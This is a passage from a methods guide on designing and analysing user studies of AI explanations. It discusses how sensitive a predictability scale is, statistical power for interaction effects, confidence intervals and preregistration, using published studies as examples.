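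The scale was less sensitive in a second test, with another 200 people and a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. Adding random noise to the classifier made people worse at predicting it, but they didn't feel it was less predictable. People who saw saliency maps found it more predictable than people who saw bar charts of the same information, but they weren't any better at predicting it. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive, which they couldn't do with invented shapes. A scale validated on one task can therefore fail to detect an important difference on another.

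The researchers also report that perceived predictability predicted people's accuracy. However, the plain correlation was only 0.05, and the association appeared in a model that adjusted for trust and several other scores. Trust correlated with perceived predictability at 0.56, and in the model, higher trust was associated with lower accuracy. The positive result may therefore depend on the adjustment for trust, and a researcher who used the new scale alone would learn almost nothing about who could predict the classifier.

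### How many raters and how many items?

An interaction is often harder to detect than an average difference. If two factors both vary between people, such as explanation method and stated accuracy, the interaction is the difference between two differences. Its margin of error is twice that of either factor's average effect, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and 16 times as many to detect an interaction half that size.

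*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 60 people in each of four groups. It reports an 80% chance of detecting an average difference in accuracy of 3.70 percentage points, and the same chance of detecting 5.93 points for an interaction or a comparison of two groups. The 5.93 figure seems to fit only the comparison of two groups. By the usual formula, an interaction across all four groups would have to be at least 7.4 points to have that chance of being detected.

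An interaction between method and correctness can be easier to detect, because each person rates both right and wrong answers, so their generosity cancels out when the two are compared. The table shows the smallest effects that a study with 100 raters per method would have an 80% chance of detecting if the standard deviations were 1 for generosity, 1.2 for the error in each rating, and 0.5 for how strongly people react to a wrong answer.

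| Reviews per person (half right, half wrong) | Average difference between methods | Interaction with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |
| 24 | 0.41 points | 0.28 points |

These figures assume that B's advantage is the same for every review. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the interaction has to be about 0.53 points for the 24-review study to detect it. Even an unlimited number of raters would lower this only to about 0.46, so going lower would require more reviews.

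Small studies often produce results that are compatible with very different conclusions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether explanations affected people's accuracy differently when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The interaction was not significant, with an odds ratio of 0.83 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86. That interval is compatible with explanations helping much more when the AI was right, much more when it was wrong, or equally in both cases.

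### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers have to decide whom to exclude, which variables to adjust for, which interactions to test, whether to use an ordinal model and whether to standardise. Even if each decision had only two options, there would be 32 possible analyses, and a researcher who tried them all could easily find a significant result by chance. Preregistering the choices reduces that risk.

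Truss and colleagues preregistered that their main analysis would include all participants. Only 75 of the 128 passed every attention and honesty check, and many researchers would have excluded the other 53. Without the preregistration, readers might wonder whether the team kept them because the results looked better that way.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* started with a random effect for each trial within each participant but removed it from the final model. Researchers can prepare for such changes by writing down in advance which terms they will drop first if they can't fit the full model.

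Preregistration does not correct a mistake in the analysis plan. If the plan includes adjusting for trust measured after the explanation, the worked example will still give −0.4.
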